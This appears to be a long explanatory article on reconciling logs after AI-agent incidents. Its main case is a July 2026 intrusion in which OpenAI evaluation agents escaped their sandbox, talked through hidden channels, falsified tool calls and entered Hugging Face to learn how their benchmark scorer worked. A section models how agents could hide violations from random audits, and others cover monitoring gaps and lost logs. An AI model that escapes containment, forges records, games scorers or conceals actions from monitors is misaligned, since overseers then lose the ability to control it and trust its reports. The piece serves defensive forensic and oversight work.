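| Finding | Agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of transcripts | Models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs |
| Effect on records | Some outputs in the transcripts the investigators read were false | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see |

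These statements conflict only if they concern the same logs. OpenAI does not identify the logs its graders and monitors read, and the investigators do not say whether the transcripts they received were among them. The two accounts can be read together in at least three ways.

The monitors may have a separate source that the agents never reached. Some agents edited logs inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism had recorded. A further copy for the monitors could likewise have been unaffected by the false tool calls.

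OpenAI may also be using "affected" in a narrower sense, to mean that an agent changed an entry after the system had written it. The investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded in doing this. A log that accurately stores a false output could be called intact, although a reader would still learn something false from it.

The logs may instead be the same, in which case OpenAI's statement is wrong or its review missed the 96 transcripts. The LessWrong post calls the statement proven false, but this assumes that the investigators and the monitors read the same record, which the published evidence does not show. OpenAI's statement about the graders is easier to accept, because the agents expected the benchmark's scorer to read their transcripts, but OpenAI's version did not run that check.

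OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what the monitors' log contains for one false tool call, alongside the investigators' copy and any process entry from outside the agent's machine. The investigators did not make this comparison. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work.

The 7 per cent figure is probably too low, because the AI model that the investigators used to search for falsified calls missed some they knew about. They also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but noted that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave nothing to find. They thought such attempts were unlikely to have occurred, since they would then have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity.

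Ordinary gaps were more common than falsification. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because a container reset removed recent entries. An unknown number also ended too early. An investigator who treated every gap as tampering would have wrongly accused most of the agents.

### How the defender's record fails

Security monitoring can also miss events when a machine is very busy, because they arrive faster than the software can process them. Linux's audit system holds waiting events in a queue of limited size. Once the queue is full, it discards new events and counts how many it lost. An investigator can tell from the count that the record is incomplete, but not which events are missing. Losses also tend to occur when an agent is most active, for example while it compiles a large program, so an average loss rate can understate how much is missing from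 those periods.

Some machines have no sensor. An administrator may have forgotten to install one, or a container may shut down before its sensor starts. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that it needed broader and more consistent visibility across its research systems. It is adding sensors on individual machines and setting a common minimum for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative changes.

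A company can find missing sensors by comparing its sensor list with the cloud provider's list of machines. If the provider lists 400 machines and only 385 sent a heartbeat that day, the company needs to explain the other 15. The provider's list has to include every machine that existed at any time that day, because a list made at midnight would omit containers that ran only in the afternoon.

Anyone who copies the credential a sensor uses to send entries to the collector may be able to send false entries in that machine's name. An administrator's credential for the monitoring system is more dangerous, because it may let an intruder switch sensors off or exclude a folder from recording. If an agent could read either credential, the defender's record is no longer independent of the agent. Each machine should have its own credential, valid only for adding entries, and the monitoring system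 should keep the log of changes to its own settings somewhere else.

### Testing coverage with known actions

A company can test whether a record is complete by performing some harmless actions and checking that the record contains them. For example, it might create 300 test snapshots, delete them through the same tools its agents use, and look for the 300 deletions in the cloud audit log.

If the log has all 300, the miss rate may still be above zero. Suppose that the log misses each action with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all n of them is:

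(1 − p)ⁿ

If the miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and a higher miss rate would make that chance smaller. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. When a test of n cases finds no misses, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

| Test actions | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
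|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1 per cent allows up to 10,000 missing entries in a million actions, so a lost entry could still explain A3. If the cloud log missed 1 per cent of deletions and the agent's tools wrongly reported success in 0.1 per cent of calls, a lost entry would be about ten times as likely as a false report before the investigator looked at any other evidence.

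The result applies only to actions like those tested. If all 300 deletions came from one machine on a quiet morning, the test is weak evidence about a busy afternoon or a machine without a sensor. The company should test on different machines, with different tools and at different times, and include scripts and processes that keep running after a call ends. An intruder who knows of an unmonitored route will use it every time, so a low average miss rate offers no protection against that intruder. OpenAI plans to use automated probers to test regularly whether its controls work as intended.

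Investigators can run a similar check on past records by sampling events from one set and searching for them in another. Wijk and colleagues chose 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. Because the transcripts had gaps, however, they estimated that they had only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

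A sample of 100 gives a fairly rough estimate. If the investigators had found 92 of the messages, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share present would be about 85 to 96 per cent. The check also could not detect messages that never reached the investigators' copy of the board. OpenAI estimated that this copy held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same software, and some agents also exchanged information elsewhere.

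### Estimating what both records missed

Investigators can use two incomplete records to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that the agent-side record has 950 actions and the defender-side record has 900, with 870 in both. Of the 900 actions that the defender recorded, the agent side also has 870, or 96.7 per cent. If the agent side recorded the same share of all actions, its 950 entries are 96.7 per cent of the total:

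total ≈ 950 × 900 / 870 ≈ 983

The two records together contain 950 + 900 − 870 = 980 different actions, so an estimated total of about three actions appear in neither.

The estimate depends on the two sides missing actions independently, meaning that an action the agent side missed is no more likely than any other to be missing from the defender side. If the agents also performed 200 actions on a machine where the platform kept no log and the security team had no sensor, the true total would be about 1,183. The estimate would stay at 983, because none of those actions would appear in the counts of 950, 900 and 870. The company would believe it had recorded 99.7 per cent of its agents' actions when it had recorded about 83 per cent.

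A partial blind spot has the same effect to a lesser degree. If both records tend to miss very short processes, the actions the defender caught are mostly those that are easier to record. The agent side is likely to have those too, so the overlap of 96.7 per cent overstates its coverage of the actions the defender missed. A relay that carries both logs would create the same problem.

Matching errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If the software failed to pair 20 entries that belonged together, the overlap would fall to 850 and the estimate would rise to about 1,006. If it wrongly paired 20 entries, the overlap would rise to 890 and the estimate would fall to about 961, which is fewer actions than the two records actually contain. A company should therefore check a sample of its matches before treating the estimate as a probable minimum. Even then, the estimate would be too high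 if the two systems tend to cover different kinds of action, because the overlap would be unusually small.

### How audits can encourage concealment

An organisation that cannot reconcile every run might choose some at random, as a tax authority does with tax returns. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of how agents that understood such a system would respond. In the model, stronger auditing deters some violations but leads the agents that still break the rules to hide their violations better.

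The agent in the model chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it. This effort lowers the agent's payoff but makes an audit less likely to find anything. The provider sets the penalty and commits to choosing at random how to check the run. The agent knows the probability of each kind of check and picks the action with the best expected result.

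A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let g be the agent's gain from the violation, a the chance of an audit, s the penalty, d the chance that an audit finds the violation, and k the cost of concealing it:

expected result = g − (a × s × d) − k

Suppose the penalty is 10. An audit finds an unconcealed violation 80 per cent of the time and a concealed one 20 per cent of the time, and concealment reduces the agent's payoff by 3.

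| Chance of an audit | Expected cost without concealment | Expected cost with concealment | What violators do | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 | 3.8 | Leave the evidence | 32% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 4.6 | Conceal it | 16% |

An agent that gains 4 from a violation would break the rules at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one. An agent that gains 5 would break them at both, and doubling the number of audits would halve its chance of getting caught. A manager who saw fewer detected violations might think the audits had worked better than they did.

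Economists who study law enforcement usually recommend rare audits with severe penalties. With people, this has limited effect because nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own. The provider of an AI agent can set a much higher penalty because it writes the agent's training objective. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can then deter every type of agent, if some evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot find out in advance whether it faces an audit.

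If concealment can erase the evidence completely, no penalty is large enough to deter every violation. In the example, an agent that could reduce d to zero at a cost of 3 would gain from any violation worth more than 3, whatever the penalty. The provider would have to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from cheating, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when it cannot complete a task properly.

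Audits are also less effective if the agent can learn about them in advance. Suppose a violation is worth 5 units to the agent, and finding out whether a run will be audited uses up 1 unit. Finding out is worthwhile whenever the chance of no audit is above 20 per cent, since the agent can then limit its cheating to unaudited runs. To remove this incentive, the company would have to audit at least 80 per cent of runs, however large the penalty. It is safer to select runs for reconciliation after they end, from records the agent can no longer change.

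Under the model, the penalty and the timing were the main causes of the failure in the July incident. A disqualified agent could lose no more than the credit for its task, and an agent that stopped earned nothing, so trying to cheat was never worse than giving up. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it. According to Gans and Holden, evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it.

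*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the incident as a large population of agents, similarly concludes that the more credible a check on how an agent obtained its answer, the greater the incentive to tamper with the evidence. The paper favors raising the agents' expectation of getting caught, for example with honeytokens, which are false pieces of data that alert the defender when someone uses them. However, it treats that expectation as a known constant, whereas in practice a company would have to estimate it.

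Both results are theoretical. A real agent may misjudge the probability of an audit, and a formal penalty may not change how it ranks its options. Concealment may also use none of the agent's own resources if it runs on the provider's computing power. The prediction that better audits lead to better concealment is still a good reason to test the records with known actions and not to treat a fall in detected violations as proof of improvement.

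### How long records last

Many records disappear because nobody arranged to keep them. Each product has its own default retention period, and reconciliation is possible only until the first required record expires.

| Record | Default period |
|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's machine | 30 days |
| Sign-in logs in Microsoft's Entra ID | 7 days on the free plan, 30 days on the main paid plans |
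| Event history in AWS CloudTrail | 90 days |

CloudTrail's event history includes administrative actions such as deleting a snapshot, but not routine access to stored files. Customers have to set up separate storage to record file access, or to keep any events for longer than the event history does.

These periods are short compared with how long it can take to discover an incident. Services Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's access to its portal 84 days after it happened. An organisation that relied on these defaults and learned of an incident equally late would have six days left to save its CloudTrail history. The sign-in logs and transcripts would have expired almost eight weeks earlier. The developer and the affected organisation may also keep records for different periods, so one side's evidence may expire before the other side knows anyone needs it. Whoever discovers an incident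 first should suspend deletion at once and ask the other side to do the same.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Six months would have covered the delay in the Australian case.

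These logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Other duties did begin in August 2026, including transparency rules and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, notes that people often misstate what changed that month.

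The logging rules will not cover many agents even after those dates. An agent that deletes old snapshots for an ordinary company would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would have to choose its own retention period. The Act also does not require hash chains or outside witnesses, so a company could keep a log for six months without being able to show that nobody had changed it.

Scheduled deletion makes tampering harder to detect, because expired entries and removed entries both leave gaps. The company can distinguish them by logging each scheduled deletion, along with the number of entries deleted and the hash of the last one. If A1 and A2 had expired, an investigator with the stored hash of 340 could still calculate 31 × 340 + 104, take the remainder and confirm that A3's hash is 674.

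## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: two organisations compare records

In the invented example, one company held every record and could compare them at any time. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence of a real intrusion, and for several days neither knew that the other had the rest.

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet. They found a way out through Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages, and took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for a similar benchmark, CyberGym. From there they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

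### What each company held

Hugging Face had its own platform's logs and some of the intruder's, which victims less often have. According to the company's summary of its investigation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox while stopping the intrusion. They matched the entries to commands and benchmark submissions, and then to logs from Hugging Face's own servers.

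The reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face puts the total at 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 3,779 of them to 9 July and 1,135 to 10 July, so about 28 per cent came before the agents entered production. Hugging Face probably had only the recovered logs for most of these earlier actions, because its own servers could record only what reached them.

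The total is a poor measure of damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one object that contained 136 keys, which mattered more than the denials.

Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that analysts recovered from them after reproducing the encryption key.

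According to SANS, which trains security staff, the recovered material also mixed records of events with agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malicious software. An analyst could mistake an agent's description of an action for the action itself.

Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days. The published timeline therefore depends partly on a model's reading of the logs.

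OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, its package server's logs and the alerts from its security monitoring. The monitoring raised two alerts before the intrusion. On 27 June, it flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

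Another alert came on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made Artifactory unavailable. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the importance of the messages between agents.

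The next alert in OpenAI's published list of key events came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after a Hugging Face server first disclosed data to the agents. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In June, however, the staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, and still let the evaluation continue.

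### What the outside investigators received

METR and Redwood Research had a much larger share of the agent-side record than Hugging Face did. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The copy had about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them file fragments. Once reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

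How OpenAI selected the transcripts affects what they can show. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 by searching ExploitGym runs for the name of the main message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using that board could have appeared in the first set but not the second.

The transcripts had missing timestamps, incomplete runs and some false tool calls. The message board held only some of the agents' communication, because they also used other channels, including other parts of Artifactory and datasets on Hugging Face. Agents could also have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had regained administrator access to Artifactory a day earlier.

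The investigators found no sign that anyone had altered the board, and their searches suggested that the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. But they had no transcripts from 19 July to check for changes made that day.

The scope was also narrow, covering only 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw just one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server on 6 July. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

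The investigators had six days on the premises, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a graph, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an agent's deceptive change to a code repository without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors and expect that others remain.

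They did not compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs, and they relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face. Their findings are therefore strong evidence of how the agents reasoned and cooperated, but weaker evidence of what happened on Hugging Face's machines.

### How the investigations met

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew the attacker was an autonomous agent system but not which model powered it. The disclosure described the attacker's methods in general terms but listed no stolen credentials, server names or accounts, so another company had nothing specific to search for in its own logs.

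OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI, lists this contact under 16 July. OpenAI's report gives 17 July, which seems the better date.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests to identity services from accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert and before any evidence pointed to Hugging Face.

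OpenAI and Hugging Face found a link between their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an account at an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

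None of this evidence was conclusive by itself:

| Evidence | What it connects | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Secrets in OpenAI's preserved files and secrets stolen from Hugging Face | Another intruder could have copied them, since the agents posted some secrets in public places |
| Name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | Hugging Face's evidence and a machine at OpenAI | Someone who knew the name could have planted it |
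| Organization 1 account | The storage location in both investigations | The account's password had leaked online, so other people could have used it |

The credentials, the server name and the account were much stronger evidence together than separately, because an innocent explanation would have to account for all three. OpenAI treated them in roughly this way, taking the credentials as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, and the server name and account as further support.

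The companies might have made the connection sooner if Hugging Face had been able to share exact identifiers on 16 July, such as hashes of the stolen credentials. Publishing a hash is much safer than publishing the credential itself, because a long random credential is practically impossible to guess from its hash. Any company that found Hugging Face credentials in its own files could have hashed them and looked for a match.

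This would not have brought the discovery forward to 16 July, because OpenAI found the credentials only after its own alert, but it could have saved OpenAI from having to ask. Publishing the server's name might have helped more, since OpenAI would presumably have recognised it at once.

### Why single runs were hard to identify

The match on 20 July connected Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI's evaluation, but it did not show which of the evaluation's many thousands of runs took a particular action.

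One reason was that many research workloads shared an Artifactory credential until early July, so the account name in the server's log did not show which workload had made a request. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads after the outage, but by the afternoon of 9 July agents had obtained anonymous tokens, which were valid for a year and did not identify the run either.

The credentials in Hugging Face's logs were just as ambiguous. On 10 July, an agent found ordinary Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Production credentials followed at 05:04 the next morning. Anyone who read the board could use them, so a log entry might name a user whose only involvement was leaking a credential, when the request came from an agent that had no part in finding it.

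Network addresses did little to distinguish the runs. Many requests reached Hugging Face through the Modal sandbox and others through public web services, so the address often belonged to a relay. Methods were no more useful for telling the runs apart. After an agent running on the research model worked out how to run commands on a Hugging Face server, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the technique on a different server.

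To Hugging Face, all this could look like the work of one intruder, and its summary refers to "the agent" throughout. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

The agents chose their own names on the message board. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a different agent with the same task joined and took a name that also began with PHASEONE. The investigators at first thought the word meant a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

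Several runs could have the same task, so a name based on the task did not identify a single run. A name also did not always correspond to one continuous memory. When a container reset, the agent's memory went back to an earlier point but its messages stayed on the board, so the agent could find messages under its own name that it did not remember writing.

To identify a message's author reliably, the investigators had to find the transcript entry for the action that wrote it. Similarly, the snapshot company traced a deletion to a process instead of trusting the name svc-ops. Finding the action was possible for most messages because OpenAI had kept the transcripts, but Hugging Face could not have done it alone.

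### Comparing the timelines

The companies published separate timelines, both in UTC. The Hugging Face entries below come from Dubach's and noze's accounts of Hugging Face's reconstruction, and the OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's technical report. Root access means full control of a machine, and a cluster is a group of machines that run software together.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
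| Control of the Modal sandbox | First recovered root command at 04:01 on 9 July | First code execution at 08:30 and first confirmed root access at 11:34 on 9 July |
| Entry into production | 11 July | First data disclosed at 04:38 and first command run at 16:07 on 11 July |
| Container with access to its host machine's files | 19:53 on 11 July | Early on 12 July, in a separate cluster |
| Administrator access through a shared connector | 22:43 on 11 July | Around midnight at the end of 11 July |
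| Machines joined to Hugging Face's private network | A compromised server at 21:23 on 11 July; access from the sandbox the next day | The sandbox at 22:59 on 12 July |
| Last entry | 14:14 on 13 July | 00:54 on 13 July, for activity against Hugging Face |

Most of these differences can be reconciled. OpenAI's list covers key events, so its lack of a Hugging Face entry after 00:54 does not mean the agents had stopped. The records probably refer to different containers, since OpenAI places the one it describes in a separate cluster. OpenAI has no entry for the server that joined the private network on 11 July, but it records an agent extracting the necessary key about an hour earlier, at 20:18.

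The timing for the connector is less clear. Hugging Face's time, 22:43, is more than an hour before OpenAI's. Two agents may have used the same credential at different times, or one company may have recorded when the credential was stolen and the other when it was used. OpenAI's records show an agent reading the secret shortly before midnight, which is still later than Hugging Face's time.

The two records disagree most about the Modal sandbox. Hugging Face records the first root command at 04:01, which is 4 hours 29 minutes before OpenAI's first entry for code execution, at 08:30, and 7 hours 33 minutes before OpenAI's first confirmed root access. Running a command as root requires running code, so if both companies mean the same sandbox and the 04:01 entry is correct, the code execution at 08:30 cannot have been the first.

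OpenAI's list is consistent with the earlier time. At 03:32, an agent posted an access key for the sandbox and full instructions for breaking into it. Another agent could have used them within half an hour, but the post doesn't show that one did.

One explanation is that OpenAI's evidence was incomplete. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined had gaps, and the run that sent the 04:01 command might have been missing or cut short. Hugging Face used logs from the sandbox itself, where the command would have left a trace whichever run sent it. This explanation fits what we know about both records, but neither company has confirmed it.

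The companies may also have used different standards of proof. OpenAI's 11:34 entry records "confirmed" root access, limited to one command per submission, and a separate entry at 20:16 covers a continuous session. Hugging Face's entry records the first root-level command it recovered. If OpenAI waited for clear proof of root access, that could explain the 11:34 time, but it explains the 08:30 time less well, because OpenAI lists that event only as the first code execution.

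A clock error seems less likely. Hugging Face matched actions from the sandbox with its own platform logs, and a four-hour error should have been obvious by 11 July, when the agents were active in both places. A wrong time zone would also produce a gap close to a whole number of hours, and neither gap is, though the entries may describe different commands.

Hugging Face may also have misread an entry. The recovered logs contained a lot of text written by agents, which a model helped to interpret. But noze quotes the command, which includes a standard request for the name of the current account. If the reply to that request has survived, it should show whether the command ran as root.

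The published evidence does not settle the question, but a fairly simple check might. The command contains an unusual marker word, which OpenAI could search for in its transcripts and package-server logs. A match would identify the run and provide a second timestamp for the same action. No match would make a gap in OpenAI's records the more likely explanation.

### What the transcripts changed

A transcript can help explain a similar disagreement about the message board. OpenAI dates the first write to the board on the rebuilt server to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the start of the main board to about 23:00. They also report that the agent that founded it had discovered how to create directories on the server seven hours before it used a directory's name as a message, which puts the discovery at about 16:00. Both times can therefore be right, because the time in the server's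 log is probably that of the agent's first test, and the time in the transcript that of its first message.

Counts in the two accounts can also differ. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues describe a discovery at about 09:40 but mention two working credentials. The times are consistent, so this looks like one discovery. The agent may have tested two credentials before posting the rest, but this is not in either account.

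The records also appear to conflict over Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, the company's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code) or branches (separate lines of changes). OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository on 13 July and proposed a change, which triggered an automated test. Dubach reports a narrower finding by Hugging Face, that the software it shipped contained no unauthorised changes. This agrees with OpenAI's account, which says that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without a release. A reviewer who looked only at the current branches would not have seen the deleted branch.

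The transcripts made the most difference to the question of motive. Hugging Face could see that the agents had sought out five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks, and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. OpenAI's report gives a similar motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

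Hugging Face's conclusion was reasonable given the files involved. The transcripts are better evidence on this point because they show the agents discussing the problem at length before the attack. They are still imperfect evidence because the investigators read most of them through another model's summaries.

The reports also share sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI for its account of the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, and Wijk and colleagues took technical details from both companies. When all three describe the escape in the same way, they may be repeating OpenAI's account.

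### A record that neither company kept

Another source of evidence had been publicly accessible since July. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described almost a million web links the agents had created, mostly through a link-shortening site. Each link held a piece of code and the address of the next link. The researchers followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads (scripts and other data the agents had sent).

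The researchers told Hugging Face on 21 September. The company confirmed that the payloads duplicated material it already had from its own investigation. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners but had not known of this list.

This supports Hugging Face's reconstruction, because the links came from a service that neither company ran. The support is limited because Hugging Face itself judged the payloads to be duplicates, and a payload shows what an agent tried to run, not whether it ran. The 80,000 payloads also cannot be compared directly with the 17,613 actions, since one action may have used many payloads and some payloads may not have led to any action.

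On 11 September, three of the researchers learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product, Parse, in June. They looked for traces of that activity and instead found the links to the Hugging Face attack.

### Two slower notifications

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In two other cases from the same months, the developer seems to have made the discovery, and the affected organisations waited much longer to find out.

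In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic made the case public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police received the tip, but it was marked as spam. They could not have learned from a spam folder that an AI agent had written it during a test. Anthropic probably found the tip through the agent-side record, since it disclosed the case among the results of an investigation into its own models.

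Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The spam label limited the harm only by luck. If an officer had taken the tip seriously, the police could have spent those two months pursuing a false lead.

The OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal in June was more serious, because the agent accessed non-public files. Services Australia was not notified for 84 days, but Goli's dates do not show how much of that time OpenAI took to notice the breach and how much it took to report it, or which record revealed it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

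| Case | Who apparently noticed first | Likely source | Time until the other side knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its security monitoring | About nine days from entry into production to the match with OpenAI |
| Police tip | Anthropic | Its investigation of its models' actions | About two months |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Not established | 84 days |

The two agencies would have needed different information to find the events in their own records. With the exact text of the tip, the police could have searched for it, even in a spam folder. Services Australia would have needed the times of access, the network addresses and the file names, and its logs from June would have had to still exist.
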